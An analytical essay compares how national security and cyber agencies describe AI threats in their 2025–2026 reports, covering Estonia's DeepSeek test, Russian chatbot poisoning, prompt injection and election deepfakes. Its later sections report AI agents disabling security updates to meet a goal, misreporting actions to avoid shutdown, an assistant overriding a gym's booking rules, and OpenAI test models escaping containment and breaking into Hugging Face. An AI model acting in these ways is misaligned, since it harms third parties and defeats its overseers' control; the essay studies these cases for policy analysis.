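In February 2026, Norway's domestic security service predicted that foreign states would target Norwegian organisations that year with cyber operations in which AI "plays a key role". None of the Dutch, German, Canadian or Australian reports and speeches tied a prediction about AI to a particular year and target. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, also unusually, questioned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and published some of the answers.

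The Norwegian Police Security Service (PST), which investigates espionage, sabotage and terrorism inside Norway, published its forecast in *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) on 6 February. The Norwegian Intelligence Service, the country's foreign intelligence service, released its own outlook, *Focus 2026* (2026), at the same time. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) covers threats from abroad, above all from Russia, and the annual review by KAPO (2026), the Estonian Internal Security Service, covers threats inside the country. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) published *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026) in August.

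The services of Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania also publish yearly assessments, and their views on AI may differ from the Norwegian and Estonian findings.

### Forecasts with and without probabilities

PST has five standard terms of likelihood but uses them only for politically motivated violence. It defines them in words, so that "likely" means "there is good reason to expect". It gives an even chance that Islamist extremists will attempt an attack in Norway in 2026, and the same for right-wing extremists. In its cyber forecast, PST writes only that it "expects" the attacks, which could mean 60% or 95%.

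NZSIS attaches percentages to its terms, but they differ from those on the British Probability Yardstick:

| Phrase | NZSIS | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 1–10% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 15–20% | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 25–50% | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–70% | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 75–85% | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 90–99% | 95–100% |

An event with a 30% chance is "unlikely" on the UK's probability scale and a "realistic possibility" on New Zealand's, although both countries belong to the same intelligence alliance. The two scales agree much better above 50%.

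NZSIS rarely applies its likelihood terms to AI. In the closest case, it says it is "possible" that hostile actors will misuse 3D printing and drones, which generative AI has made easier to use, before the government can update its laws. "Possibly" means 25–50% on the NZSIS scale, but the service may be using "possible" in its everyday sense here. The Norwegian Intelligence Service calls a major Russian advance in Ukraine in the coming months "highly unlikely" but gives no likelihood for its statements about AI in propaganda and biological weapons.

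### Norway's forecast of cyberattacks with AI

PST gives two reasons for its forecast. AI can help at every stage of a data breach, so an attack needs fewer people. It also helps attackers trick people into giving them access, known as social engineering, because fake pictures, video, text or sound can make a false identity convincing.

PST does not mention AI in its accounts of attacks in 2025, but some of those attacks relied on false identities. Iranian hackers wrote to activists in Norway while posing as journalists interested in their work. They often suggested an online meeting, and after a long exchange persuaded the activists to download malware or reveal a password. North Koreans used forged identity documents to get jobs as remote IT developers at Western companies, and their salaries may help fund the country's weapons programmes. Both methods take a lot of time for each victim.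 A language model could keep up many such conversations at once, so PST's forecast is a reasonable extension of what it has already seen.

Commercial contractors are another reason, besides AI, to expect more attacks. PST writes that they have significantly increased the capacity of the Chinese services. Some also break into networks on their own initiative and try to sell the access, which makes targets harder to predict.

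It will be hard to judge whether the forecast came true, because PST doesn't define a "key role" and a victim may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI. PST gives no number of attacks, so a single one would arguably be enough to fulfil it. The suspected AI-enabled intrusion that Canada announced in November 2026 makes the forecast more believable but is not evidence about Norway. PST's next assessment, due in early 2027, will be its first regular opportunity to report what happened.

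### Estonia's test of DeepSeek

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 report, describes DeepSeek's answers to questions about Estonia, China and Ukraine. The service compared some of these answers with those from Western AI systems.

| Subject of the question | DeepSeek's answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's restored independence in 1991 and the 2007 unrest in Tallinn | Relatively neutral | None given |
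| A Chinese ambassador's statement in 2023 that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law | Often a refusal, in Chinese and in English; one Chinese answer said people had misunderstood the ambassador | Western systems summarised the interview and the Baltic reactions |
| Whether Estonia's foreign ministry has ever criticised China | A polite statement about good relations, with no mention of criticism | Western systems gave recent examples |
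| Estonia's withdrawal from "16+1", a forum for China and central and eastern European countries | No explanation in Chinese | DeepSeek's English version explained the reasons |
| Russia's attack on Ukraine | About 80% official Chinese talking points | None given |
| Whether Russia committed crimes in Bucha, a Ukrainian town | A refusal | None given |

The service found that DeepSeek's answers became more evasive and ideological as the questions turned to more recent topics. It concludes that DeepSeek is a threat because it leaves out information vital to Estonia's security and promotes Chinese propaganda.

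The Estonian service's DeepSeek examples are better evidence than most of what the security services publish about AI, because anyone can put the same questions to DeepSeek. The comparisons with Western systems are the strongest part, because they show that DeepSeek withheld facts that other chatbots readily supplied. But the service does not state how many questions it asked, how often it repeated them, which version of DeepSeek it used or which Western systems it tested. Someone who gets different answers today therefore cannot tell whether the Estonian examples were unusual or DeepSeek has changed.

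The 80% figure is also hard to check, because the service paraphrases that answer. It does print a long answer to a more general question about Bucha, in which China's position takes up 52 of 174 words, or about 30%. The questions were different, so the two figures do not conflict, but 80% should not be read as typical. The Bucha answer mentions civilian casualties and the withdrawal of Russian troops but does not identify who killed the civilians, which is a more serious fault than its references to China.

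The service goes further than its evidence in two places. When asked about the war in the Donbas, DeepSeek used the words "We believe", which the service takes as clear proof that DeepSeek copies its answers from official Chinese statements. But a model trained on a lot of official text could also write "we" without copying any particular statement. The refusals are better evidence of deliberate restrictions. The service also quotes DeepSeek's description of its own guidelines, but chatbots often give wrong descriptions of how they work.

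The second overstatement is that every question put to DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI. The service fears that users abroad are helping China build AI into its ports, power grids, vehicles and cities. This could be true of people who use DeepSeek's own website or app. However, CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes DeepSeek as open-source, and an organisation that runs its own copy need not send its questions to China. Running a private copy would not remove any political slant the model learned in training, so a school worried about propaganda needs different precautions from a company worried about its data.

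CEPA discusses the Estonian test alongside two other European assessments, an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. According to CEPA, these show that leading Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, have restrictions that extend well beyond China's domestic politics. This makes it less likely that the Estonian service simply picked a few bad answers.

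None of this shows that DeepSeek has changed anyone's opinions. The service doesn't estimate how many Estonians use it or what they use it for, and someone who uses it only for programming may never see its answers about Ukraine. The answers alone also don't establish that Beijing aims to spread a distorted view of the world in the West, as the service says, because a Chinese company might produce much the same chatbot to stay out of trouble at home.

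The warning counts as "AI as tool" because the service describes DeepSeek as an instrument of Chinese propaganda. It also counts as "dependency" because people who rely on a foreign product for information may miss facts that matter to their country's security. None of the AI passages classified in the Dutch, German, Canadian and Australian publications counted as dependency. The Dutch AIVD also wrote about DeepSeek, but mentioned only its technical success.

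### Russian attempts to influence Western chatbots

The Norwegian Intelligence Service reports attempts to feed manipulated information into Western language models to make their answers match Russian interests, so avoiding Chinese products would not solve the whole problem. In KAPO's account of how this could work, Russian propagandists use AI to translate and repeat their messages automatically, aiming to fill the internet with them. Language models learn from text on the internet, and many chatbots also search it before they answer, so some of the propaganda may reach people who would never visit a Russian website.

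Neither service names a chatbot that gave a pro-Russian answer because of the manipulation. The Norwegian service describes attempts and the Estonian service describes an aim, so both statements could be correct even if the method hardly works. The two services may also have drawn on the same intelligence. Both statements belong in the "AI as tool" category because they describe Russia manipulating the systems.

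The Norwegian service is more concrete about ordinary propaganda. It writes that AI lets Russian actors produce text, pictures, video and sound on a large scale, and that this makes their claims more credible and spreads them further. Its examples are fake videos that imitated news organisations and heads of state during European elections, and cloned voices of experts and academics. It doesn't identify the elections or the experts, but it gives more detail about deepfakes than the German BfV did.

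KAPO considers propaganda more effective when it comes from local people, and its most detailed case involves a human writer. An Estonian citizen wrote many articles under a false name for Baltnews, part of a Russian state-funded media group, and an editor there told her what tone to use. A court sentenced her to six years in prison for treason and breaking sanctions, and her appeal to the Supreme Court was pending when KAPO wrote its review. A language model could now write similar articles in minutes, but the local contacts and reputation that make people trust a writer would be harder to replace.

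Kaupo Rosin, the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, also warns that an event that looks like a Russian plot is often just a coincidence. The same caution applies to AI, since a chatbot can give a wrong answer about Ukraine even if no one has manipulated it.

### AI in radicalisation and attack planning

NZSIS makes the firmest claim about the effect of extremist material made with AI. It writes that New Zealanders are accessing this material and that it is "a factor in the radicalisation of some individuals". The material includes propaganda that Islamic State supporters wrote and translated into several languages with generative AI, and recordings of Hitler's speeches that white supremacists translated and modernised with it.

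If that is right, AI propaganda is already having an effect in New Zealand. But NZSIS gives no number, and "a factor" could mean a large or a very small influence. Its two case studies of suspected extremists do not mention AI. One is about a young person whose alarming posts were probably meant to impress extremists online, and the other about someone whose interest in violence came mainly from other criminal activity.

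Norway's Police Security Service (PST) expects Islamist extremists to use AI for translation, pictures and video in 2026. Little of their propaganda is available in Norwegian, and PST thinks they will translate more. AI translation may matter more in Norway than in larger countries, because few propagandists would have translated into Norwegian by hand. But PST also writes that sympathisers still share old propaganda, so a shortage of new material may not have been holding them back.

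PST reports that minors took part in nearly half of all right-wing extremist attacks and foiled attempts in the West in 2025, compared with about 20% in earlier years. It blames online forums, gaming platforms and personal problems such as poor mental health and social exclusion, and does not link the figure to AI. It also says that targeted algorithms can lead people from open social media to more extreme content.

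PST writes that Islamists may use chatbots and that right-wing extremists may use AI tools when planning attacks, mainly to gather information. It still expects both groups to choose simple weapons such as knives, guns and home-made explosives. NZSIS is more worried about advanced weapons. It has seen people try, or hope, to obtain explosive devices and 3D-printed guns, and it writes that AI and 3D printers can make this easier, though it does not say that any of these people used AI. PST also writes that some extremists are interested in 3D-printed guns, but it thinks reliable, high-capacity ones will remain difficult to make.

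### Research institutions and military competition

PST expects foreign states to misuse guest lectures, access to specialised equipment and data from joint projects to obtain Norwegian research with military uses. It names China and Iran as examples but does not list AI among the fields at risk.

One of PST's warnings could still matter to AI researchers. A Chinese law, which the German BfV also describes, gives researchers two days to report a software flaw to the authorities. PST expects this to include flaws found in joint projects with Norwegians. A joint project that used AI to search for flaws would carry the same risk and might find many more of them, although PST doesn't discuss that case.

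In its advice to universities, NZSIS writes that the line between civilian and military technology has blurred because armies now use commercial products such as AI and drones as weapons. It also warns that some states use scholarships and exchange programmes to obtain technology secretly and to put financial pressure on academics. This comes close to describing AI as a target, but the sentence that mentions AI is about its use in war, so it counts as describing AI as a tool.

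As in Germany and Canada, the named cases involve technologies other than AI. Purple Mountain Observatory, a Chinese organisation with close links to the government, tried to install satellite-tracking equipment in New Zealand through a local company that probably did not know what the equipment could do. NZSIS and other agencies stopped the project. In another case, a Russian state-owned organisation hid its identity while trying to buy specialised components from the foreign subsidiary of a New Zealand company.

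The Norwegian Intelligence Service has a whole chapter on the global technology and arms race, but AI comes up there only in connection with biological and chemical weapons. The service writes that AI, combined with biotechnology and large datasets, makes it possible to design new toxic substances and microorganisms. It describes two ways in which this could happen:

- AI tools could produce recipes for toxic substances that standard tests would miss and that someone could order from commercial suppliers.
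- A state could use AI to search genetic and health data for traits unique to a particular group, and then try to develop an agent that harms only that group or its food supply.

The second possibility is far more speculative, because finding a genetic difference between groups would not in itself produce a weapon that works on only one of them. The service does not claim that any state has done either. Its pages on nuclear weapons don't mention AI, whereas the Dutch MIVD listed AI among the reasons the new nuclear arms race will be hard to restrain.

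### A New Zealand forecast one year later

In *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2025* (2025), NZSIS expected foreign interference and espionage to become more frequent. The 2026 report supports the espionage forecast. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners have detected a steady rise in espionage-motivated cyber activity, and NZSIS has seen Chinese military intelligence make more use of job sites and professional networks. But this cyber activity had already been rising for about two years when NZSIS made the forecast, so it only had to predict that the trend would continue.

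The evidence on interference is weaker. NZSIS writes that states increasingly threaten to withhold passports, visas and consular help from critics living in New Zealand. This is a change in method, and NZSIS gives no figures showing that interference as a whole became more common. It now writes that interference will "likely intensify", which means a 55–70% chance on its scale, but without a count of incidents, outsiders will again be unable to check whether the forecast came true.

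The 2025 report also contained several statements about AI, which can be compared with the later ones:

| NZSIS in 2025 | NZSIS in 2026 |
|---|---|
| States and extremists are making more use of AI, and propaganda looks more authentic | Gives examples and links the material to the radicalisation of some New Zealanders |
| AI "will be assisting" extremists to research and plan attacks | AI can make advanced weapons easier to obtain; no case of an attack planned with AI |
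| Some foreign intelligence services "will be using AI" to gather and analyse information | The espionage chapter mentions AI only as a commercial product that armies use |

By "will be assisting", NZSIS probably meant that it assumed this was already happening, not that it was making a forecast. A year later, NZSIS (2026) gave more detail on the claim about propaganda but still no example for the other two. It listed generative AI among its emerging areas of focus, so it had a good reason to include any example it could safely publish.

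NZSIS also wrote in 2025 that it had not seen any sophisticated state-backed information operation aimed directly at New Zealand. In 2026 it neither repeats nor withdraws this statement. It says that some states use AI to attack opponents and divide societies, but does not say whether any of them has targeted New Zealand.

### Whether these services treat AI as a hazard

Every harmful use of AI in NZSIS's 2026 report has a state or an extremist behind it, and the service does not treat AI itself as a hazard. Like the German and Austrian services, it does not use the term AI for the platform algorithms that spread extreme material. The English edition of PST's assessment also has no passage about an AI system acting outside human control. PST comes closest when it writes that AI reduces "the need for human operators" in a cyberattack. Fewer people would then be watching the software, but a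 state would still have started the attack and chosen the target.

The Norwegian Intelligence Service's passages on propaganda and biological weapons fall into the "tool" category, as does KAPO's passage on propaganda. In each, Russia or another state uses AI for its own purposes.

Among these services' reports, the summary of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's report comes closest to describing AI itself as a hazard. It states that AI "carries a range of serious risks alongside its many benefits", in a sentence that mentions no adversary. The summary recommends that the state and individual organisations adopt a strategy for using AI, with technical, legal, ethical and organisational measures. It does not specify the risks, and the advice could apply to staff pasting secret documents into a chatbot as well as to a hazard in which an AI system does something nobody asked for. Leaks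 are more likely to be the main concern, because the chapter it introduces, "What should we know about AI risks?", is in the part of the report on protecting classified information.

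## Forecasts by the cyber and signals agencies

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries warned that AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, may pursue their goals in ways nobody intended and may deceive the people who run them. The security services' reports and speeches discussed so far contain no comparable warning. The cyber and signals agencies also make more forecasts about AI than the security services do, sometimes with dates and probabilities that readers can check.

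The cyber agencies' work explains much of the difference between their reports and those of the security services. They help victims after intrusions, so they see how attackers operate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, reported 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). Cyber agencies also have more reason to publish, because people can't fix a software flaw until they are told about it, whereas a security service that describes its evidence may expose a source. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) used declassified intelligence in more than 1,100 warnings in the year to June 2026, over half of the individual warnings it sent.

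The agencies' remits may also matter. CSIS and ASIO investigate the kinds of hostile activity listed in law, while the defenders of a computer network have to deal with failures caused by spies and by programs that do things they shouldn't.

### The British assessment of AI to 2027

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It covers only the use of AI to break into systems, not disinformation. It uses the Probability Yardstick for every judgement.

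| What the NCSC expected | Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, and threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| AI further shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| The most significant development is AI that helps find flaws and write code to exploit them | Highly likely | 80–90% |
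| AI tools give more states and other groups the means to break into systems | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | 0–5% |

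The NCSC distinguishes between known flaws and zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. Once a software maker discloses a flaw, the owners of affected systems have to install the fix before attackers exploit it. By May 2025 they often had only days to do so, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten that time further. Zero-days are harder to find, and the NCSC expected AI to help mainly attackers with the skill to adapt a model or build their own.

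It forecasts that only highly capable states, with enough money, expertise and good training data, would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would rely on commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals would find ways around the models' safeguards and sell the results as a service, which would improve the abilities of novices, hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers "from a low base". The least skilled may therefore improve the most from where they started, while the most dangerous capabilities stay with states. The Dutch AIVD described only the effect on the least skilled when it wrote that attackers now need only limited technical knowledge.

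AIVD did not estimate whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. The NCSC said the answer depends on the defender. It said there would almost certainly be a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI and a large number that do not. For example, a bank with a security team might become safer while a small supplier to that bank becomes easier to attack.

The assessment also covers attacks on AI systems. Companies increasingly connect AI to their data and machinery, and attackers can hide instructions in material that the AI reads, a method known as indirect prompt injection. The NCSC thinks developers in a hurry to release products may neglect security. This part of the assessment falls under AI as dependency, and the rest falls under AI as tool. None of it falls under AI as hazard, because an attacker is behind every harm it describes.

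The judgements with the highest probabilities are the least informative. The NCSC was almost certain that AI would make intrusions "more effective", but almost any improvement would make that true. The forecast about critical systems is conditional, so if those systems stay safe the NCSC can credit better defences. The forecast about fully automated attacks is much easier to prove wrong, so it is the best one to check. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on its own scale means a 55–75% chance that a development in the field would surprise it.

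### British speeches in 2026

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that the centre was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate had stayed fairly steady since October 2025, but that hostile states now accounted for most of the incidents. The 2025 annual review counted 204 nationally significant incidents, or 3.9 a week. The steady count is slight evidence against the forecast of more frequent attacks, though it includes only the most serious cases and covers only a few months.

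In the same speech, Horne said that AI and geopolitical tension were together creating a period of "tumultuous uncertainty", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. His description is much vaguer than the 2025 assessment.

According to RUSI's summary, his later lecture there included a new forecast that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical national infrastructure. This is bolder than most 2025 forecasts because it predicts what attackers will do, not only what they will be able to do. The NCSC would still have to decide how many attacks count as "at scale".

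In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but incident counts cannot show whether the forecast was right, because attacks may increase for many other reasons. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, find flaws, trick people, write basic malware and sort stolen data. This supports the forecast but is not independent evidence, because the NCSC made both judgments.

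### Canada's assessment of AI and elections

Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) has tracked cyber threats to national elections around the world since 2015. Its 2025 report, *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, is entirely about AI. The report is based on classified and public information available up to 27 January 2025, three months before Canada's federal election.

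They examined 151 elections held in 2023 and 2024. These were 124 national elections and the 2024 European Parliament election, counted once for each of the 27 member states. They looked for reported uses of AI against each election and, for disinformation, covered the 12 months before the vote.

| Use of AI | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns with AI-made content | 7 | 53 | 60 |
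| Networks of automated accounts that used AI text or profile pictures | 3 | 33 | 36 |
| Elections in which someone harassed politicians with sexual deepfakes | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 10 | 92 | 102 |

CSE gives the number of automated networks as 34 in its key findings and 36 in the main text. The second figure must be right, because only 36 is consistent with CSE's total of 102 cases. These cases affected 41 elections, or 27% of those CSE examined.

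CSE contrasts this total with the single case that its previous edition found between 2021 and 2023. The increase is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the new edition counts ten cases in 2023 alone. CSE must have found cases that it missed the first time, or counted more kinds of activity. It also believes the new total is almost certainly too low, since AI-written text is hard to recognise.

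CSE could not attribute 49% of the activity to anyone. It attributed 19% to Russia or groups aligned with it, 17% to domestic actors (including political parties), 11% to China and 2% to Iran. Most of the security services' reports leave out domestic activity because they deal with foreign interference.

Few of the foreign campaigns reached many people. CSE cites a German intelligence estimate that 700 fake websites run by the Russian network Doppelganger received 800,000 views between November 2023 and August 2024, or about 1,100 each. A Russian deepfake that falsely accused the American vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of abuse attracted attention only after influential American commentators discussed it. CSE concludes that foreign AI-made content usually spreads only with help from people inside the target country. These findings more solidly support the German BfV's view that such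 operations often fail to reach the wider public.

CSE forecast that China, Russia and Iran would very likely (75–89%) use AI tools to try to interfere before and during Canada's 2025 election, but that AI-enabled activity was "very unlikely" to fundamentally undermine the country's democratic process. CSE defines "very unlikely" as roughly 10–30% in the text, but as 10–24% in the chart in the same document. Both ranges start at a one in ten chance, which is higher than the phrase suggests in everyday English. CSE did not choose the lower category on its scale, "almost no chance" (1–9%).

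The officials who monitored the April 2025 election found no incident that materially affected the vote. CSE had considered this the most probable outcome, but a single election cannot show whether the chance of serious damage was 1% or 30%. There is less evidence on the other forecast, that hostile states would try to use AI. CSIS's public account of the election does not mention AI, so it neither confirms nor refutes that forecast.

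### Australia's latest cyber threat report

ASD released its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* on 27 October 2026. The agency responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to June, up from 1,253 the year before, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). Incidents aimed at federal agencies or critical infrastructure rose from 461 to 576, but those aimed at national security or systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23. None cut off an essential system.

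The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) writes in the list of key actions in its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* that AI is "rapidly transforming" the threat and that organisations must also adopt AI to defend themselves. News coverage quoted the claim that AI had been "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" over the year. The Straits Times attributes this claim to the report, but Xinhua attributes it to defence minister Richard Marles, who contributed to the report. It is therefore a politician's summary and may be stronger than what ASD's analysts would write.

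The figures do not show how much of the increase is due to AI. Australians made about 82,000 reports of cybercrime, much the same as the year before, whereas one would expect a rise if AI had greatly increased ordinary crime. ASD's warnings to organisations rose by almost 80%, to more than 4,400, but that partly reflects how active ASD is. Martin gives a better indication of the warnings' value with an example from May, when ASD told 340 organisations about flaws in the web hosting software cPanel and more than 60 of them turned out to have had an incident.

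The Straits Times also quotes a sentence about "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", which the report calls a new threat in recent weeks. The sentence describes AI as a hazard, and none of the security services' annual reports discussed so far has one like it.

### Guidance on frontier models and AI agents

The cyber agencies can respond to a new AI model far faster than a security service can publish an annual report. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber skills, on 7 April 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published information about the model's implications two days later. On 30 April it published a notice on what such models can and cannot do (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by then.

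NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 18 June, advises network defenders on how to cope with the flaws that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can discover. Four days later the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint statement to business and government leaders. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* quotes Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, as "really positive" that defenders had the tools they needed. AIVD called for immediate action three months after the joint statement.

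In July, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warned that attackers may use AI to develop exploits "within hours" and to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. In 2025, the NCSC had described exploit development as taking days. The shorter time fits the NCSC's prediction, but ASD gives no measurements. The evidence is firmer for the NCSC's view that finding flaws would be the most important use of AI. In October 2026, governments and companies rushed to fix critical flaws in a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, and The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI model had been used to find them. The discovery also shows why AI's ability to find flaws is valuable to defenders. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how defenders could use AI to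 strengthen systems and improve the detection of attacks.

The six agencies' guidance on agents, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), deals with a different problem. The co-authors are the American agencies CISA and the NSA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres. Much of the guidance is about attackers who take over an agent or exploit its access to other systems. But a section on "behaviour risks" describes harm that needs no attacker:

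- **Unintended shortcuts.** An agent may achieve its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies' example is an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and so disables security updates, because they require a restart.
- **Deception.** Some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities. An agent might misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down, or behave differently when it appears to be under test.
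- **Unforeseen abilities.** A complex model may do things its makers did not anticipate, and several agents working together may turn a small error into a large failure.

The agencies recommend using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. They say that people should approve any action with serious consequences, and that the agent should not decide when it needs approval. They also advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until testing methods and standards improve.

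In August 2026, ABC News reported that someone's AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Nobody had hacked the assistant, and its owner had only wanted to go to the gym. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the incident a case of the unintended behaviour described in the joint guidance.

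### Misbehaving agents and loss of control

These warnings describe AI as a hazard, but one that falls some way short of loss of control. In most of their remedies, the agencies assume that people can still interrupt the agent, withdraw its permissions or restore an earlier version. The joint guidance does not use the phrase "loss of control".

Deception is part of both problems. An agent that misreports its actions, or behaves well only under test, makes all of those remedies less reliable because the operator may not know there is anything to correct. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the records, and preventing agents from altering those records. These precautions would also help against a more dangerous system, but the agencies discuss them as ordinary security measures for a company's network. They do not estimate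 the probability that an AI system could escape human control altogether, although the NCSC's yardstick would be well suited to expressing such an estimate.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a July 2026 case in which OpenAI tested how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards. The models left their test environment, partly by finding and exploiting a zero-day, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution to the test. They were still pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, but nobody had told them to break into another company. This failure of containment is more serious than an agent disabling updates. However, ASD does not report that anyone tried and failed to stop the models, so on this evidence it was not a lasting loss of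 control.

After an OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, which administers welfare payments, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the official response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the government's procedures work well for malicious activity but "are not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". It also found that OpenAI's first disclosure was too slow, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that people did not intend. In November the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards.

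### Whether fully automated attacks arrived early

In May 2025 the NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks by 2027, and wrote that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". The OpenAI test is the strongest evidence in these agencies' publications that this forecast was too cautious. In that test, the models found an unknown flaw, exploited it, reached the internet and entered another organisation's systems. The Australian Signals Directorate concluded that advanced AI is increasingly able to adapt to changing circumstances and, without help, combine many technical steps into sophisticated attacks.

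It may be too early to call the forecast wrong. The models were in a test without safeguards, people had set the task, and no hostile state or criminal was involved. If the NCSC meant attacks by real adversaries, AI companies' reports of intrusions run largely by AI are better evidence. "To 2027" is also ambiguous. If it includes all of 2027, the forecast period has more than a year left.

But the NCSC wrote about the *development* of such attacks, and the test showed that the technical ability existed by July 2026. On that reading, the less probable outcome happened. A Brier score measures how bad a forecast was by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Taking 30%, the middle of the NCSC's range:

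- if the test counts, the score is (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49;
- if it does not count and nothing else happens before the deadline, the score is (0 − 0.30)² = 0.09.

A 50% forecast would score 0.25 whether or not the event happened. A score of 0.49 is poor but excusable, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. The NCSC's larger mistake may have been about who would first use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected only highly capable states to do so, but in the clearest public case the models belonged to a private company testing its own product.

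## MI5 and the risk from AI systems themselves

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said his service had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He was describing a hazard, because nobody directs such systems. The Dutch, German, Canadian, Australian, Norwegian and New Zealand security services make no such statement in their latest annual reports and speeches.

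McCallum returned to the subject a year later and announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). His remarks suggest that most of the centre's work concerns people who misuse AI rather than rogue AI.

### The speech of October 2025

AI was a small part of the 2025 speech, and MI5's own short summary (MI5, 2025) does not mention it. The summary describes a more hostile world that was forcing the biggest changes to MI5's mission since the attacks of 11 September 2001, with near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from states.

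McCallum said that the British security services were using AI to work more effectively, that terrorists were using it for propaganda and to study targets, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He called autonomous systems that might escape human control "the next frontier" (The Independent, *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, 2025).

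He hedged this warning heavily, calling the risks "potential" and "future" and saying that the systems "may" evade control. He mentioned the danger of hype and scaremongering, and said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". But he said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

The two statements are consistent because "reckless" is a judgement about what to prepare for, and preparing for an event doesn't require predicting it. If an analyst put the chance of an AI system escaping control with serious consequences in the next ten years at 3%, that would be a "remote chance", the lowest category on the British Probability Yardstick. It would not be a prediction of doom, but it would still justify assigning a small team to the problem, since the harm could be very large and the team would cost little. McCallum attached no probability to his warning, so his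 audience couldn't tell whether he had 3% or 30% in mind.

The Independent reported that British spies had "begun work on tackling" the risk. McCallum himself said, more modestly, that MI5 needed to "scope out" the next frontier, which means establishing what the risk consists of. He named MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced AI models. Even in 2025, then, he was presenting the problem as one for researchers as well as spies.

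### The speech of October 2026

A year later, headlines about the speech mentioned AI. *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026) reports McCallum's warning that AI could supercharge threats from states and terrorists. He was more definite about hacking. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), he said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. He also said it could produce propaganda tailored to each person.

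His most concrete claim was that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This is firmer than the many statements by other services about what AI "can" do for extremists, because it refers to people MI5 has investigated. But "seeking to" leaves open whether the AI helped. Reconnaissance could mean asking a chatbot about the entrances to a building, which a map or a visit would also reveal, or something much more capable. If any of these people stand trial, the evidence may show whether the AI helped.

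McCallum said AI-enabled drones were adding "a new twist". He said this alongside his remark about terrorists, but it does not establish that MI5 has caught a terrorist who had such a drone.

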